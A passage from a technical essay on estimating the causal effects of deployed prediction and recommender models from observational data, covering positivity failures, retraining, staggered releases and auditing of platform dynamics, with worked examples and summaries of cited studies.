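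The general proof uses the same idea, with a function $h(x,\hat y)=M(x,f(x))$ that ignores its second input. This function agrees with $M$ on every combination of features and prediction that can occur under $f$, so no amount of data collected under $f$ can distinguish the two. But if predictions affect outcomes, $h$ and $M$ differ on the predictions of some other model. The problem is a failure of positivity, as with the bank's cutoff. It does not come from unobserved confounding, since the analyst has every feature that the model uses.

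### Randomised predictions

The first way out is to make the prediction partly random. $M(x,\hat y)$ is then identifiable for every prediction that people with features $x$ had some chance of receiving. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention that some organisations might already add noise to protect privacy. If the noise can take any value, the records cover every possible new model, though values far from the original prediction will be rare. If the noise is bounded, they cover only models that make similar predictions. (A later section describes a search engine that added noise to a live advertising system.)

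According to the paper, regulation currently prevents lenders from assigning interest rates at random. Randomness in a later decision also works, as long as the prediction affects the outcome only through that decision. But caseworkers who depart from the recommended decision, like the doctors who left high-scoring patients untreated, often have reasons that are missing from the record.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose randomising before anybody has trained a model. They assign a yes-or-no prediction to each person by the equivalent of a coin toss and test whether the two groups' outcomes differ. If the outcome occurs at rates $p_0$ and $p_1$ in the two groups, and $s=p_0+p_1$, their formula for the number of people needed per group at the usual 5% significance level is

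$$N=3.84\times\frac{2s-s^2}{2(p_0-p_1)^2}.$$

Rates of 80% and 85% require about 440 people per group, while rates of 80% and 81% require about 12,000. These numbers are too low for planning a study. The formula sets the expected difference equal to the threshold for significance, so a study of this size would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many people. The test can also miss an effect if the prediction helps some people and harms others, because the benefits and harms can cancel out.

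### A model more complex than the outcome

The second way out needs no randomness. It works if the prediction varies with the features in a more complicated way than their direct effect on the outcome does. In the paper's example, there is one feature, and

$$Y=ax+b\hat y,\qquad \hat y=cx^2+kx.$$

An analyst who knows that both effects are linear looks for coefficients $a'$ and $b'$ that reproduce the data. Matching the terms in $x^2$ requires $b'c=bc$, and matching the terms in $x$ requires $a'+b'k=a+bk$. If $c$ is not zero, the only solution is the true pair $(a, b)$, because the direct effect is linear and any curvature in the outcome must come from the prediction. If $c=0$, only the second equation remains, and infinitely many pairs satisfy it.

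Mendler-Dünner and colleagues generalise this to any class of direct effects that is closed under addition and scaling, as long as the prediction enters linearly and the deployed model is not a multiple of a function in the class. They consider this last condition natural because modern models often have far more parameters than they need to describe the relationship.

However, even a small violation of this condition can cause a large error. Suppose the direct effect is $ax+ex^2$, with a slight curve, but the analyst assumes it is linear. The analyst then attributes the $ex^2$ term to the prediction and estimates $b'=b+e/c$ instead of $b$. With $b=0.5$, $c=0.1$ and $e=0.05$, the estimate is 1, twice the true value.

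Retraining also tends to destroy the difference in complexity. If each refit reproduces the average outcome exactly, the next model is $ax+b(cx^2+kx)$, so its curvature is $bc$ instead of $c$. With $b=0.5$, 1/32 of the original curvature remains after five refits. At a stable point the model is the straight line $ax/(1-b)$, and the method fails. For any direct effect $g$ in this linear setting, the stable model is $g(x)/(1-b)$, a multiple of $g$, so the method fails there too. Since a stable model predicts the average outcome correctly, a regression can also fit the data perfectly by giving the prediction a coefficient of 1 and ignoring the features, whatever the true value of $b$.

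### Predictions with only a few values

The third solution uses models that return categories instead of continuous scores. Suppose an agency labels people "high" or "low", and average earnings are \$40,000 just below the boundary and \$43,000 just above it. If everything else changes smoothly there, being labeled "high" instead of "low" raises average earnings by \$3,000 for people near the boundary. This is the regression discontinuity design from the hospital case.

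To extend the result to everybody, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the effects are separable, meaning the outcome is one function of the features plus another function of the prediction. The label is then worth \$3,000 to everyone. Without this assumption, the estimate applies only near the boundary, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also points out. Separability would fail if, for example, a low label did more harm to people with little education than to graduates who have other ways of finding work.

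Researchers have also extended off-policy estimation, which appeared in the lending case, to deterministic rules. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2022) proves that its method converges to the true performance for a class of rules that includes deterministic ones, and applies it to coupons on an online platform. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses randomness in users' clicks rather than in the ranking. Any such method needs extra structure or another source of variation, because the earlier proof rules out methods that have neither.

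### The census experiment

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these results on 195,665 records from the 2018 census data for California. They kept the real features but simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true effect. They fitted a linear model $w^\top X$ to the original incomes and used it to generate the training data, with $Y=w^\top X+b\hat Y$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. They then replaced this model with one fitted to randomly shuffled incomes, and measured how well an analyst who had seen only the first model's data could predict the new outcomes. They repeated each experiment ten times.

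With a deterministic linear model, adding the prediction as a feature made the analyst's forecasts worse. The fitted model was $(1+b)\hat Y$, which attributes the whole outcome to the prediction. Without that feature, the fitted model was $(1+b)\,w^\top X$. Both fit the training data, but their errors differ under the new model. For a person with $w^\top X=3$, $b=0.5$ and a new prediction of 1, the forecast is 1.5 with the feature and 4.5 without it.

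| | Forecast | True average outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction included as a feature | 1.5 | 3.5 | −2 |
| Features only | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

In general, the error is the distance between the old and new predictions if the analyst includes the prediction, and $b$ times that distance otherwise. Including the prediction therefore doubles the error at $b=0.5$ and multiplies it by ten at $b=0.1$. It would reduce the error only if $b$ were above 1.

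Three further versions of the simulation changed how the first model produced its predictions. One added noise with a standard deviation of 1, another gave the model squares and products of the features, and the third rounded its output to four values. Each change was enough for the analyst's model to match one trained directly on data from the new deployment, as long as the analyst included the prediction as a feature.

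In further tests, even a little noise was enough with about 200,000 records. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the estimated effect is about $1/(s\sqrt n)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the added noise and $n$ is the number of records. For $s=0.1$, it is 0.02 with 200,000 records but 0.14 with 5,000, which is large compared with an effect of 0.5. Errors also grew with the distance between the old and new models, and the researchers recommend changing a deployed model gradually.

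The analyst's model had the right form in these main tests. In additional tests on census and credit data, it had the wrong form, but including the prediction still usually helped, except when predictions had almost no effect on outcomes. The experiments confirm the theory under simulated effects, but they give no evidence about how strongly real income predictions affect income.

They also leave out effects between people. Suppose a person's outcome depends on their own prediction with strength 0.5 and on their neighbours' average prediction with strength 0.2. An experiment that changes one person's prediction would measure an effect of 0.5, but replacing the model also changes the neighbours' predictions, for a total effect of up to 0.7. The paper shows that ordinary deployment data are enough to identify the total effect if neighbours always receive the same predictions. Adding independent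 noise to each prediction makes the effect of a person's own prediction identifiable, but it can hide the total effect because neighbours no longer receive the same predictions.

### From one model to a sequence

The same difficulty arises for whole models. A bank may want to know what would have happened if it had skipped a refit or used another model for a year. Medical statisticians study similar questions about treatments that doctors adjust over time, using a result by James Robins called the g-formula. Let $D_t$ be the data recorded while $\theta_t$ is in use, and take the records from before the first model as given. The average outcome in the last of $T$ steps is then

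$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{T-1}\mid do(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{T-1})\big]=\sum_{d_0,\dots,d_{T-2}}\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{T-1}\mid d_0,\dots,d_{T-2},\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{T-1}\big]\prod_{t=0}^{T-2}P\big(d_t\mid d_0,\dots,d_{t-1},\theta_0,\dots,\theta_t\big).$$

The formula builds up the history one step at a time, using the probability of each data set given the models chosen so far and the earlier data. It has no factor for the retraining rule, because the intervention replaces that rule.

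*Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* lists the conditions for using the formula. Exchangeability requires that, given the recorded past, the choice of the next model is independent of unrecorded causes of later outcomes. Automatic retraining satisfies this condition unusually well, since the code uses only the recorded data. Consistency requires that a model has the same effect whether someone deploys it on purpose or retraining produces it.

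Positivity requires each model in the planned sequence to have a non-zero probability after any history that the plan could produce. If a deterministic retraining rule $R$ computes each model from the past, then

$$P\big(\theta_t=\theta'\mid d_0,\dots,d_{t-1},\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{t-1}\big)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\theta'=R(d_0,\dots,d_{t-1},\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{t-1}),\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

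Every alternative model therefore has probability zero, and the formula requires the distribution of data under models that never followed that history. It can evaluate only the plan of retraining as before. Records from many banks with the same rule would not help, because any two banks with the same history would also have the same next model.

As in the lending case, parameter tying offers a partial escape. If models affect people only through their own predictions, the analyst can pool all the steps to estimate $M(x,\hat y)$ instead of the effect of a whole model. Each relevant combination of features and prediction must then occur at some step. Calculating effects over several steps also requires knowing how predictions change the population state. (The next section shows how behaviour over several steps can help to identify such effects.)

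### Seeds, sampling noise and staggered releases

Retraining is rarely fully deterministic. Training a neural network depends on a random seed, which determines the network's starting values and the order of its examples, so the same data can lead to many different models. But if the bank deploys only one of them, everyone with the same features still gets the same prediction in that step, and twelve refits provide only twelve random draws. The bank could get more random variation in its predictions by training several models at once with different seeds and assigning applicants to them at random. Even then, changing the seed would not produce a fundamentally different model, such as one that ignores postcodes. For a logistic regression with a single best fit, the seed hardly matters.

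The training data also contain sampling noise, so a different group of applicants would have produced a slightly different model. This noise can act as a natural experiment if chance variation in one group affects later applicants only through the model. That assumption is plausible when the applicants are new at each step, but not when the same borrowers return.

To see how much it helps, take the single-number model from the section on loan applicants, refitted each time to the average outcome of $n$ people. Now $\theta_{t+1}=1+b\theta_t$ plus sampling noise, and the analyst can estimate $b$ by regressing each model on the one before. After $T$ refits the standard error is about

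$$\sqrt{\frac{1-b^2}{T}}.$$

The number of people cancels out, because a larger group reduces the chance variation in the model and the noise in the next outcome by the same factor. With $b=0.5$, twelve refits give a standard error of 0.25. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 300 refits, or 75 years of quarterly retraining, and everything else must stay the same during that time. With 100,000 people per step and a yes-or-no outcome, sampling noise moves the average by at most about 0.16 percentage points, less than an ordinary change in the economy might.

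A staggered release is much more informative. If a company introduces a new model in half of its regions first, people with the same features receive different predictions at the same time, and a recession affects both groups. The company should choose the regions at random. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compared non-random estimates with an experiment and found that, because of selection, simple differences between groups missed the true effects by a meaningful margin, though careful adjustment could recover them. Even if the regions are random, the groups stay separate only until the next refit if the company then trains a single model on data from both.

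### Pooling successive versions

Without a staggered release, an analyst might still hope to get the missing variation from the sequence of versions. If version 1 gives a group high scores and version 2 gives the same group low scores, the combined records contain both. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) justifies this approach for online advertising. If a system always shows one advertisement on Monday and another on Tuesday, and equal numbers of similar users arrive on both days, the analyst can treat the choice of advertisement as a coin toss.

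The justification requires users on both days to come from the same distribution and to respond in the same way. Suppose version 1 of a bank's model labels a group of borrowers high-risk, and version 2 labels them low-risk. The high-risk label leads to a higher interest rate, which raises their default rate by 0.05. Meanwhile, a recession raises everyone's base risk by 0.1.

| Borrowers | Default rate under version 1 | Default rate under version 2 |
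|---|---|---|
| Label changes from high-risk to low-risk | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Low-risk under both versions | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Pooling the two versions for the first group makes a high-risk label appear to lower the default rate by 0.05, when it actually raises it by 0.05. The error equals the 0.1 shift in base risk and does not shrink with more borrowers. Successive versions restore positivity, but only by comparing people at different times, so the estimate relies on parameter tying instead of randomisation.

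The bias can be larger with continuous scores because the analyst divides the change in outcomes by the change in scores. If base risk shifts by 0.01 and the scores change by 0.02, the estimated effect per unit of score is off by 0.5. As retraining approaches a stable point, the scores change less but outside conditions may change as much as before, so the estimate becomes less reliable.

The second row of the table, for borrowers whose label stayed the same, shows that base risk rose by 0.1. Subtracting this from the first group's rise of 0.05 gives −0.05, the correct effect of removing the high-risk label. This method, called difference-in-differences, requires base risk to change equally in both groups. Retraining makes this doubtful, because it changes a group's scores precisely when that group's outcomes have changed. If a local industry recovers, defaults there fall, the next version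 lowers the scores, and a continued recovery then looks like an effect of the lower scores. Strehl and his co-authors assume that the rules do not depend on the data used to evaluate them. Retraining on the pooled records violates this assumption, and in 2010 they called the case where it fails an important open problem.

Recent methods for sequential evaluation still have the same limits. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) requires overlap and requires the value of each decision rule to stay constant over time. It warns that the value may change when the population changes or people tire of a treatment.

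When a company releases a new language model to everyone at once, there is no unexposed group, and marketing and press coverage arrive at the same time. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (Tribbia, 2026) therefore compares only people using the same version, rather than comparing versions directly. A new version may improve more at coding than at creative writing, so users benefit to different degrees depending on what they do. The method measures each user's mix of tasks over a few early weeks and keeps it fixed, because users may shift towards tasks at which the model has improved.

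Tribbia tested the method on 100,000 simulated users over 26 weeks and three versions. The main analysis recovered about 88% of the true effect. Correcting for errors in measuring the task mix raised this to 102% (confidence interval 92% to 111%). Using observed quality without controlling for the version recovered 63%. The comparison would still be biased if programmers' use was growing faster than novelists' for other reasons, and the simulated data cannot show whether that is happening.

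### Bounds from an earlier trial

If a company has run a randomised trial of an earlier model, it can sometimes bound the effect of an update. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) considers a trial in which some hospitals receive alerts for patients whose risk exceeds a threshold and others receive none. Suppose an update lowers the threshold. Patients between the new and old thresholds would now trigger alerts, but no such patient in the trial did. Their survival rate under the update could be anything from 0 to 1, so if they make up 10% of patients, the bounds on overall survival are at least 10 percentage points apart.

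Even when the old and new models make the same prediction, doctors may respond more readily to an alert from a model they trust. This adds a path in the graph from the model to the outcome that bypasses the patient's own prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues rule out such a path. Chen and Oberst assume that, for the same alert, a more accurate model never leads to a worse outcome. They recommend that the trial include several models that flag different patients, which covers more combinations and lets researchers test this assumption.

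Their simulation also shows why accuracy is a poor substitute for such evidence. The values they give imply that one untested model is 62.5% accurate and leads to 48% survival, while another is 47.5% accurate and leads to 71% survival. The more accurate model flags the sickest patients, for whom an alert makes little difference.

*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) tightens the bounds by assuming that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. It also lets trust depend on how well the model performs for each type of patient. The method requires that making a prediction does not affect whether it is correct. This is reasonable for a diagnosis, since predicting pneumonia doesn't change whether a scan shows it, but an income prediction can change the income it predicts.

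## A video platform whose recommendations follow from past viewing

Online platforms base recommendations on people's past behaviour, so their records do not show what people would have done without the recommendations. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon, sees a hat recommended and clicks on it. Analysts who count such clicks have attributed roughly 10–30% of sites' activity and revenue to recommendations, but some of these shoppers would have searched for the product anyway.

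*Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) examines when an outside auditor can recover the effect from ordinary records of a platform that randomises nothing. The auditor cannot do so from a single deployment step, for the same reason as with the income scores. But viewers return week after week, and records over several weeks contain information that a single step lacks.

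In their main example, $x_t$ is the number of hours a viewer spends on each category of video in week $t$, together with any other measurements the platform acts on, such as revenue per category. The platform's action $u_t$ is the number of videos it recommends to that viewer from each category. The auditor wants the performative effect of one week's recommendations on the next week's viewing,

$$\mathbb{E}[x_t\mid do(u_{t-1}=u)]-\mathbb{E}[x_t\mid do(u_{t-1}=u')].$$

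### The whole past as one confounder

The usual graph for this problem has three nodes. The node $z$ stands for all earlier viewing and recommendations, and has arrows into the recommendations $u$ and the viewing $x$. A third arrow runs from $u$ to $x$. If the platform computes its recommendations from $z$, the auditor cannot find viewers with the same past but different recommendations, so positivity fails.

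Some randomness in the recommendations would not help much, because $z$ is so large. A year of weekly figures for ten categories contains 1,040 numbers per viewer, and hardly any two viewers would have the same ones. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) proves that strict positivity limits how far the average characteristics of treated and untreated people can differ, and that this limit tightens as the number of characteristics grows.

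### The same past, week by week

Cheng and colleagues replace $z$ with an unrolled graph in which

$$x_t=f(x_{t-1})+g(u_{t-1})+\xi_t,\qquad u_t=h(x_t)+r(u_{t-1}).$$

The function $f$ describes how much of a viewer's interest lasts from one week to the next, and $g$ describes the effect of recommendations, which the auditor wants to know. The shock $\xi_t$ is a change in viewing unrelated to the platform or to earlier viewing, such as one caused by a news event. The platform responds to current viewing through $h$ and carries over part of its earlier recommendations through $r$, which keeps it from overreacting to a single week. The graph has no separate node for the model's parameters, so $h$ and $r$ also have to account for any retraining.

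In this graph, older viewing and older recommendations can affect $x_T$ only through $x_{T-1}$ and $u_{T-1}$. The auditor therefore needs to hold only the last viewing value fixed:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_T\mid do(u_{T-1}=u)]=\int \mathbb{E}[x_T\mid u_{T-1}=u,\,x_{T-1}=x]\;p(x)\,dx,$$

where $p$ is the distribution of $x_{T-1}$ across viewers.

This formula helps the auditor by not holding $u_{T-2}$ fixed. Two people who watched the same videos last week can receive different recommendations if their recommendations differed the week before. Holding $u_{T-2}$ fixed would introduce no confounding, but it would determine $u_{T-1}$ completely, so positivity would fail again.

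### How two shocks create the missing variation

Suppose there is one category, cooking, and we measure viewing and recommendations as differences from a viewer's usual level. Let

$$x_t=0.5\,x_{t-1}+0.25\,u_{t-1}+\xi_t,\qquad u_t=x_t+0.5\,u_{t-1}.$$

Each additional recommendation adds a quarter of an hour of viewing the following week. The auditor does not know this and has to find it from the records of viewers like Ana and Ben, who both start at their usual levels. Ana plans a dinner party in week 1 and watches two more hours than usual. Ben buys an oven in week 2, which adds an hour and a half to his viewing.

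| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Shock in week 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Viewing in week 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Recommendations in week 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Shock in week 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Viewing in week 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Recommendations in week 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Viewing in week 3, with no new shock | 1.375 | 1.125 |

Ana's shock raised her recommendations in week 1, and the platform carried half of that increase into week 2. Ben's shock then raised his viewing to match hers. Their latest viewing is now the same, but their recommendations differ by one, which causes the difference of 0.25 hours in their week 3 viewing. Real viewers also have shocks in week 3, but these average out over many such pairs.

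Both shocks are necessary here. Without shocks in week 1, everybody gets the same recommendations that week, so recommendations in week 2 equal viewing in week 2. Without shocks in week 2, everybody's viewing falls to 0.75 times its week 1 level, and recommendations in week 2 are always 5/3 of viewing. Either way, viewers with the same viewing get the same recommendations. If recommendations always equal viewing, for example, then persistence of 0.5 and a recommendation effect of 0.25 produce the same data as persistence of 0.75 and no recommendation effect.

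Cheng and colleagues prove the general version for functions of any shape. Two consecutive shocks before week $T$ are enough if each shock can take any value and the platform is "responsive". A platform is responsive if a change in one week's viewing can, through the carry-over, move the next week's recommendations to any level in every category. They also show that one shock can be too few, with an example in which all viewers start from the same point. If viewers' earlier recommendations varied for unrelated reasons, that variation could replace the first shock.

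The method fails on a platform without carry-over, however many shocks there are, because the platform's recommendations depend only on the latest viewing. One of the paper's examples is a recommender that takes a single training step each week, so its new recommendations mix the old ones with the latest viewing. This recommender is responsive unless it ignores the new viewing or discards the old recommendations entirely, as a platform would if it refitted its model from scratch on only the latest week's data.

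Control engineers face the same problem when they study a machine already running under automatic control. Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) show in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* that engineers can identify the machine's behaviour without disturbing it if the controller's memory or delay is long enough relative to the machine's own. Otherwise, they can add a sufficiently varied test signal.

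### One shock in a longer record

If all four functions are linear, the equations become $x_t=Ax_{t-1}+Bu_{t-1}+\xi_t$ and $u_t=Cx_t+Du_{t-1}$, where $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are matrices. The auditor needs to find $B$, and a single shock can then be enough if the auditor observes the weeks that follow it.

In the cooking example, suppose that only week 1 has a shock, of size $s$. Viewing in the three weeks is $s$, $0.75s$ and $0.6875s$, and recommendations in the first two are $s$ and $1.25s$. Write $a$ for the unknown persistence and $b$ for the unknown effect of a recommendation. The two transitions give

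$$a+b=0.75,\qquad 0.75a+1.25b=0.6875,$$

and the only solution is $a=0.5$, $b=0.25$. An auditor who saw only weeks 2 and 3 would have the second equation alone, which infinitely many pairs satisfy. Without carry-over, the second equation would merely repeat the first.

The paper's two-stage regression uses the same information. It first estimates how well a week's viewing predicts that week's recommendations and the next week's viewing. It then tests whether viewers who received more recommendations than predicted also watch more than predicted the next week. In the example, recommendations in week 2 exceed their predicted level by $0.5s$ and viewing in week 3 exceeds its predicted level by $0.125s$, a ratio of 0.25.

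With several categories, the shock has to move recommendations in enough different ways for the auditor to tell their effects apart. If the record contains $K$ weeks of recommendations, the condition is that the matrix

$$[\,DC,\;D^2C,\;\dots,\;D^{K-1}C\,]$$

has full row rank. $C$ converts viewing into recommendations, and each $D$ carries them over for another week. In words, viewers could bring about any mix of recommendations in the final week by changing what they watched in earlier weeks, even with their final week's viewing held fixed. $C$ does not appear on its own because the platform's immediate response to viewing always accompanies that viewing, so the auditor cannot separate their effects.

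For example, suppose a platform responds directly only to the viewing of cooking videos. Each week, it carries over half of the previous week's cooking and baking recommendations, and adds baking recommendations equal to half of the previous week's cooking recommendations. If a shock adds one cooking recommendation, the carry-over adds 0.5 recommendations in each category a week later. The auditor can learn only the combined effect of cooking and baking recommendations from this equal mixture. After another week, the carry-over is 0.25 for cooking and 0.5 for baking, and the auditor can use the two different mixtures to separate the two effects. A longer record therefore makes the condition easier to satisfy.

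Additional shocks seem to help in the same way. The researchers simulated a system with 100 categories in which the platform responded to only 80 independent combinations of viewing. With a short record, two shocks were enough to identify the effects, but one was not. They leave a general theorem combining long records with several shocks to future work.

The linear result relies on the assumed form of the effects rather than on positivity. The method that separates a curved income prediction from a straight-line direct effect relies on the same kind of assumption, and either can be wrong if the assumed form is wrong.

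### A simulated recommender with a memory of three steps

Cheng and colleagues tested the approach with RecLab, a recommender system simulator, using 2,000 users and 1,000 items on four topics. At each step, every user receives one item and rates it from 1 to 5, mostly according to a fixed preference for its topic. The rating rises by 1 if the user has had the same topic within the last three recommendations, so the true memory is three steps. The researchers call this effect an echo chamber.

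They followed one user for 751 steps and estimated the average rating that would result from recommending topic 1. To adjust for the past, they held the user's last one, two or three ratings fixed. They compared a recommender that picks items at random with EASE, a standard recommender trained on past ratings, which they either left unchanged or kept retraining.

| Recommender | Estimate with one lag | Estimate with two lags | Combinations of three past ratings never followed by topic 1 |
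|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.58 | 4.56 | 4 of 27 |
| EASE, unchanged | 4.65 | 4.66 | 5 of 26 |
| EASE, retrained | 4.68 | 4.69 | 4 of 27 |

The estimates with one and two lags agree closely. With the correct three lags, the formula gives no estimate, because it needs an average rating for every combination of past ratings, and some combinations never occurred together with topic 1. These combinations made up 4.1% to 6.6% of the steps.

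The random recommender also has gaps, even though it satisfies positivity by design, so at least some of the gaps come from having only 751 steps. A small sample can cause problems for an auditor even when the graph is correct.

Agreement between the results with one lag and with two is only weak evidence that one lag is enough, since both leave out the third step, so a comparison with the true effect is more informative. The user's basic rating for topic 1 is 4.076, and a random recommender repeats a topic within three steps with probability $1-(3/4)^3\approx0.58$, so the researchers put the true average at 4.65. Their estimate from resampled data with one lag was 4.61. If the maximum rating of 5 also applies in echo chambers, the true value is about 4.6 and the estimate is even closer. For the retrained EASE, the estimate was 4.74 against a benchmark of 4.76, which is rough because it uses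 how often the user was in an echo chamber on any topic.

The researchers also tried filling each gap with the user's overall average rating. The program then always returned a number, but the estimates fell as the researchers added lags, because filled-in values made up more of the result. This error shrank with more data. An auditor who uses such software should therefore ask how many combinations were missing.

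### What each additional lag costs

The comparison of Ana and Ben is fair only if Ana's viewing in week 1 has no direct effect on her viewing in week 3. Suppose that each hour in week 1 adds 0.1 hours in week 3, perhaps because people return to a recipe after two weeks. Ana's two hours add 0.2 to the difference, and the auditor estimates an effect of 0.45 instead of 0.25. The method is open to this error because it relies on older viewing for variation in recommendations, and an overlooked lag means that older viewing also affects later viewing directly.

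The auditor can correct this by holding viewing in week 1 fixed as well. The remaining variation in recommendations must then come from before week 1. Because the carry-over is 0.5, each additional lag at least halves the remaining variation, so the auditor needs at least four times as many viewers for the same precision, and at least 64 times as many for three additional lags. Setting the Markov order too low biases the estimate, but setting it too high may leave no usable comparisons in the record.

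Cheng and colleagues give an even steeper rule of thumb for methods that compare matching histories directly: if $n$ observations are enough for one lag, about $n^K$ are needed for $K$ lags. For example, if 100 observations are enough for one lag, about a million are needed for three lags.

The same pattern appeared in real data on avocado sales in two regions of the United States from 2015 to 2018. Demand replaced viewing and price replaced recommendations, and each was classed as high or low.

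| Past demand values held fixed | Histories with no high price | Histories with no low price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 5 | 5 of 31 | 0 of 31 |
| 7 | 36 of 89 | 16 of 89 |
| 9 | 73 of 145 | 40 of 145 |

With one or three lags, a high price reduced estimated demand by about 15%. With seven or more, the formula gave no estimate for either price. The researchers conclude that using one lag avoids these missing estimates while still describing the market accurately. The table supports the claim about missing estimates. To test accuracy, the researchers resampled the data and measured how far each estimate differed from a reference value. But the reference value used the same number of lags as the estimates, so this test cannot reveal bias from lags that both leave out.

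Another test used artificial data in which the researchers knew the missing lags. They generated 256 short sequences with direct effects from older steps, then compared a method that assumed an order of one with a method that adjusted for the whole recorded past. When the older effects were at most as strong as the recent ones, assuming an order of one gave the smaller error with about 8 or more variables per step. When the older effects were 10 to 1,000 times as strong, it did so with about 77 or more. With so many variables and only 256 sequences, even the better method may be poor.

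An auditor can estimate the order from data. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, present a test of whether the latest state and action are enough to predict what follows, and apply it to data from mobile health studies. *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* (2024) addresses how many past steps are necessary. If the test indicates more lags than the data can support, the auditor could report estimates for several orders, along with the share of histories that each order leaves without a comparison.

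Weighting can help with histories in which some recommendations were very unlikely. *Overlap-weighted orthogonal meta-learner for treatment effect estimation over time* (2025) proposes a method to stabilise estimates for such histories, provided that no probability is zero. *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds* (2025) removes this requirement by using weights that adapt to failures of positivity. Such weights generally shift the answer towards people whose treatment could have been different, so the auditor learns less about everybody else.

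### What an outside auditor could check

The assumption of independent shocks is the most likely to fail, because trends often last more than a week. Suppose 30% of each shock carries over into the next week's shock. Ben's 1.5 hours in week 2 then add 0.45 hours in week 3, and he watches 0.2 hours more than Ana despite having one recommendation fewer. The auditor would conclude that recommendations reduce viewing. *When Do Treatment Changes Identify Causal Effects?* (2026) reports a related failure in studies that use changes in a treatment over time. Restricting how the treatment affects outcomes does not fix the design if the shocks behind the treatment are correlated from one period to the next.

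The two-shock theorem still holds if, instead of full independence, we assume only that the final week's shock has the same average whatever the previous week's viewing and recommendations were. Ben's lingering interest violates this weaker assumption too. The auditor can look for such problems by testing whether older records still help to predict viewing once the latest viewing and recommendations are known. If they do, either shocks persist, viewers have longer memories, or a hidden population state affects viewing, and each of these can bias the estimate.

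Shocks must also differ between viewers. Cheng and colleagues expect them to come from news events, economic changes and new trends, but these often affect millions of people at once. If everybody's viewing rises by the same amount, a million viewers supply only one observation of a shock. The auditor can subtract each week's average from the data to see how much individual variation is left.

The equations also assume that the auditor observes every input the platform uses to make recommendations. A real platform may also use searches, likes or location, and if these predict next week's viewing, they confound the comparison. The auditor cannot tell from viewing records whether the platform uses such inputs, and would need its documentation or a list of its inputs to find out.

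If positivity holds, the auditor can test whether the effects are separable, as the equations assume, by estimating the effect of recommendations separately for light and heavy viewers. If the effects are not separable, the two-shock method's adjustment formula still gives the average effect for that week's viewers, but this average may change from week to week. The one-shock method depends on separability because it assumes linear effects. The simulation violates separability because the effect of a topic depends on what the user received before.

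An auditor can use automated accounts to find out whether the platform is responsive. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) describes more than 150 Google accounts whose viewing histories the researchers could clear and replace with those of real users. An auditor could give two such accounts the same viewing history for the latest week but different histories before it. If their recommendations differ, the platform has the carry-over that the method needs.

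This test should include categories that the platform rarely shows. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment with celebrity-related content, describes an "inaction zone", where a recommender shows a viewer too little of a category to collect the behavioural data that would justify changing its recommendations. Small shocks to viewing in that category would then never affect the recommendations.

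The importance of constant dynamics depends on the data. An auditor who compares many viewers in the same week needs constant dynamics only to apply the result to other weeks. The RecLab experiment followed one user over time, so it relied on constant dynamics throughout, and the researchers checked that the user's time in echo chambers stayed fairly constant. The one-shock method also relies on this assumption. In the cooking example, if persistence is 0.5 in the first transition and 0.6 in the second, the two equations give a recommendation effect of 0.4 instead of 0.25. The auditor can check whether the dynamics are constant by comparing estimates from different periods, especially before and after known changes to the algorithm.

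The range of histories may change even if the mechanisms stay constant. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports that, in simulations based on real data sets, individuals' consumption became less diverse as the loop continued, for every recommender tested. Combinations that are common in early records could therefore disappear from later ones.

An experiment can check all the assumptions together. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates the effect of Netflix's recommendations from incidental variation, then tests the model with a randomised trial. The trial ran for five weeks with eight groups of about a million users, and each group saw more of one kind of title. Outsiders can't run such a trial, but they can sometimes experiment without the platform's help. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2024 study of online search that used a browser extension to randomise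 the position of content for participants and measure the effect on their clicks.

Some platforms already choose content partly at random. For these, *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes a method that needs only two additions to the usual log: at least one item that the user could have seen but did not, and an estimate of how likely the platform was to show that item relative to the one it showed.

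## Search advertising: random noise added to a live system

A company that runs a predictive system can add a small random number to some quantity inside the system instead of waiting for chance variation in its records. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes how Microsoft did this with the advertisements on its search engine, Bing.

When somebody enters a query, the system collects the eligible ads and their bids, the amounts advertisers will pay per click. A model estimates the probability that the user will click on each ad. An ad's rank-score is its bid times this probability, and the system chooses the layout with the highest total score. An ad can appear in the "mainline", the most prominent part of the page, only if its score reaches a minimum called the reserve. Otherwise it can only appear in the sidebar.

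### One copy of the graph per page

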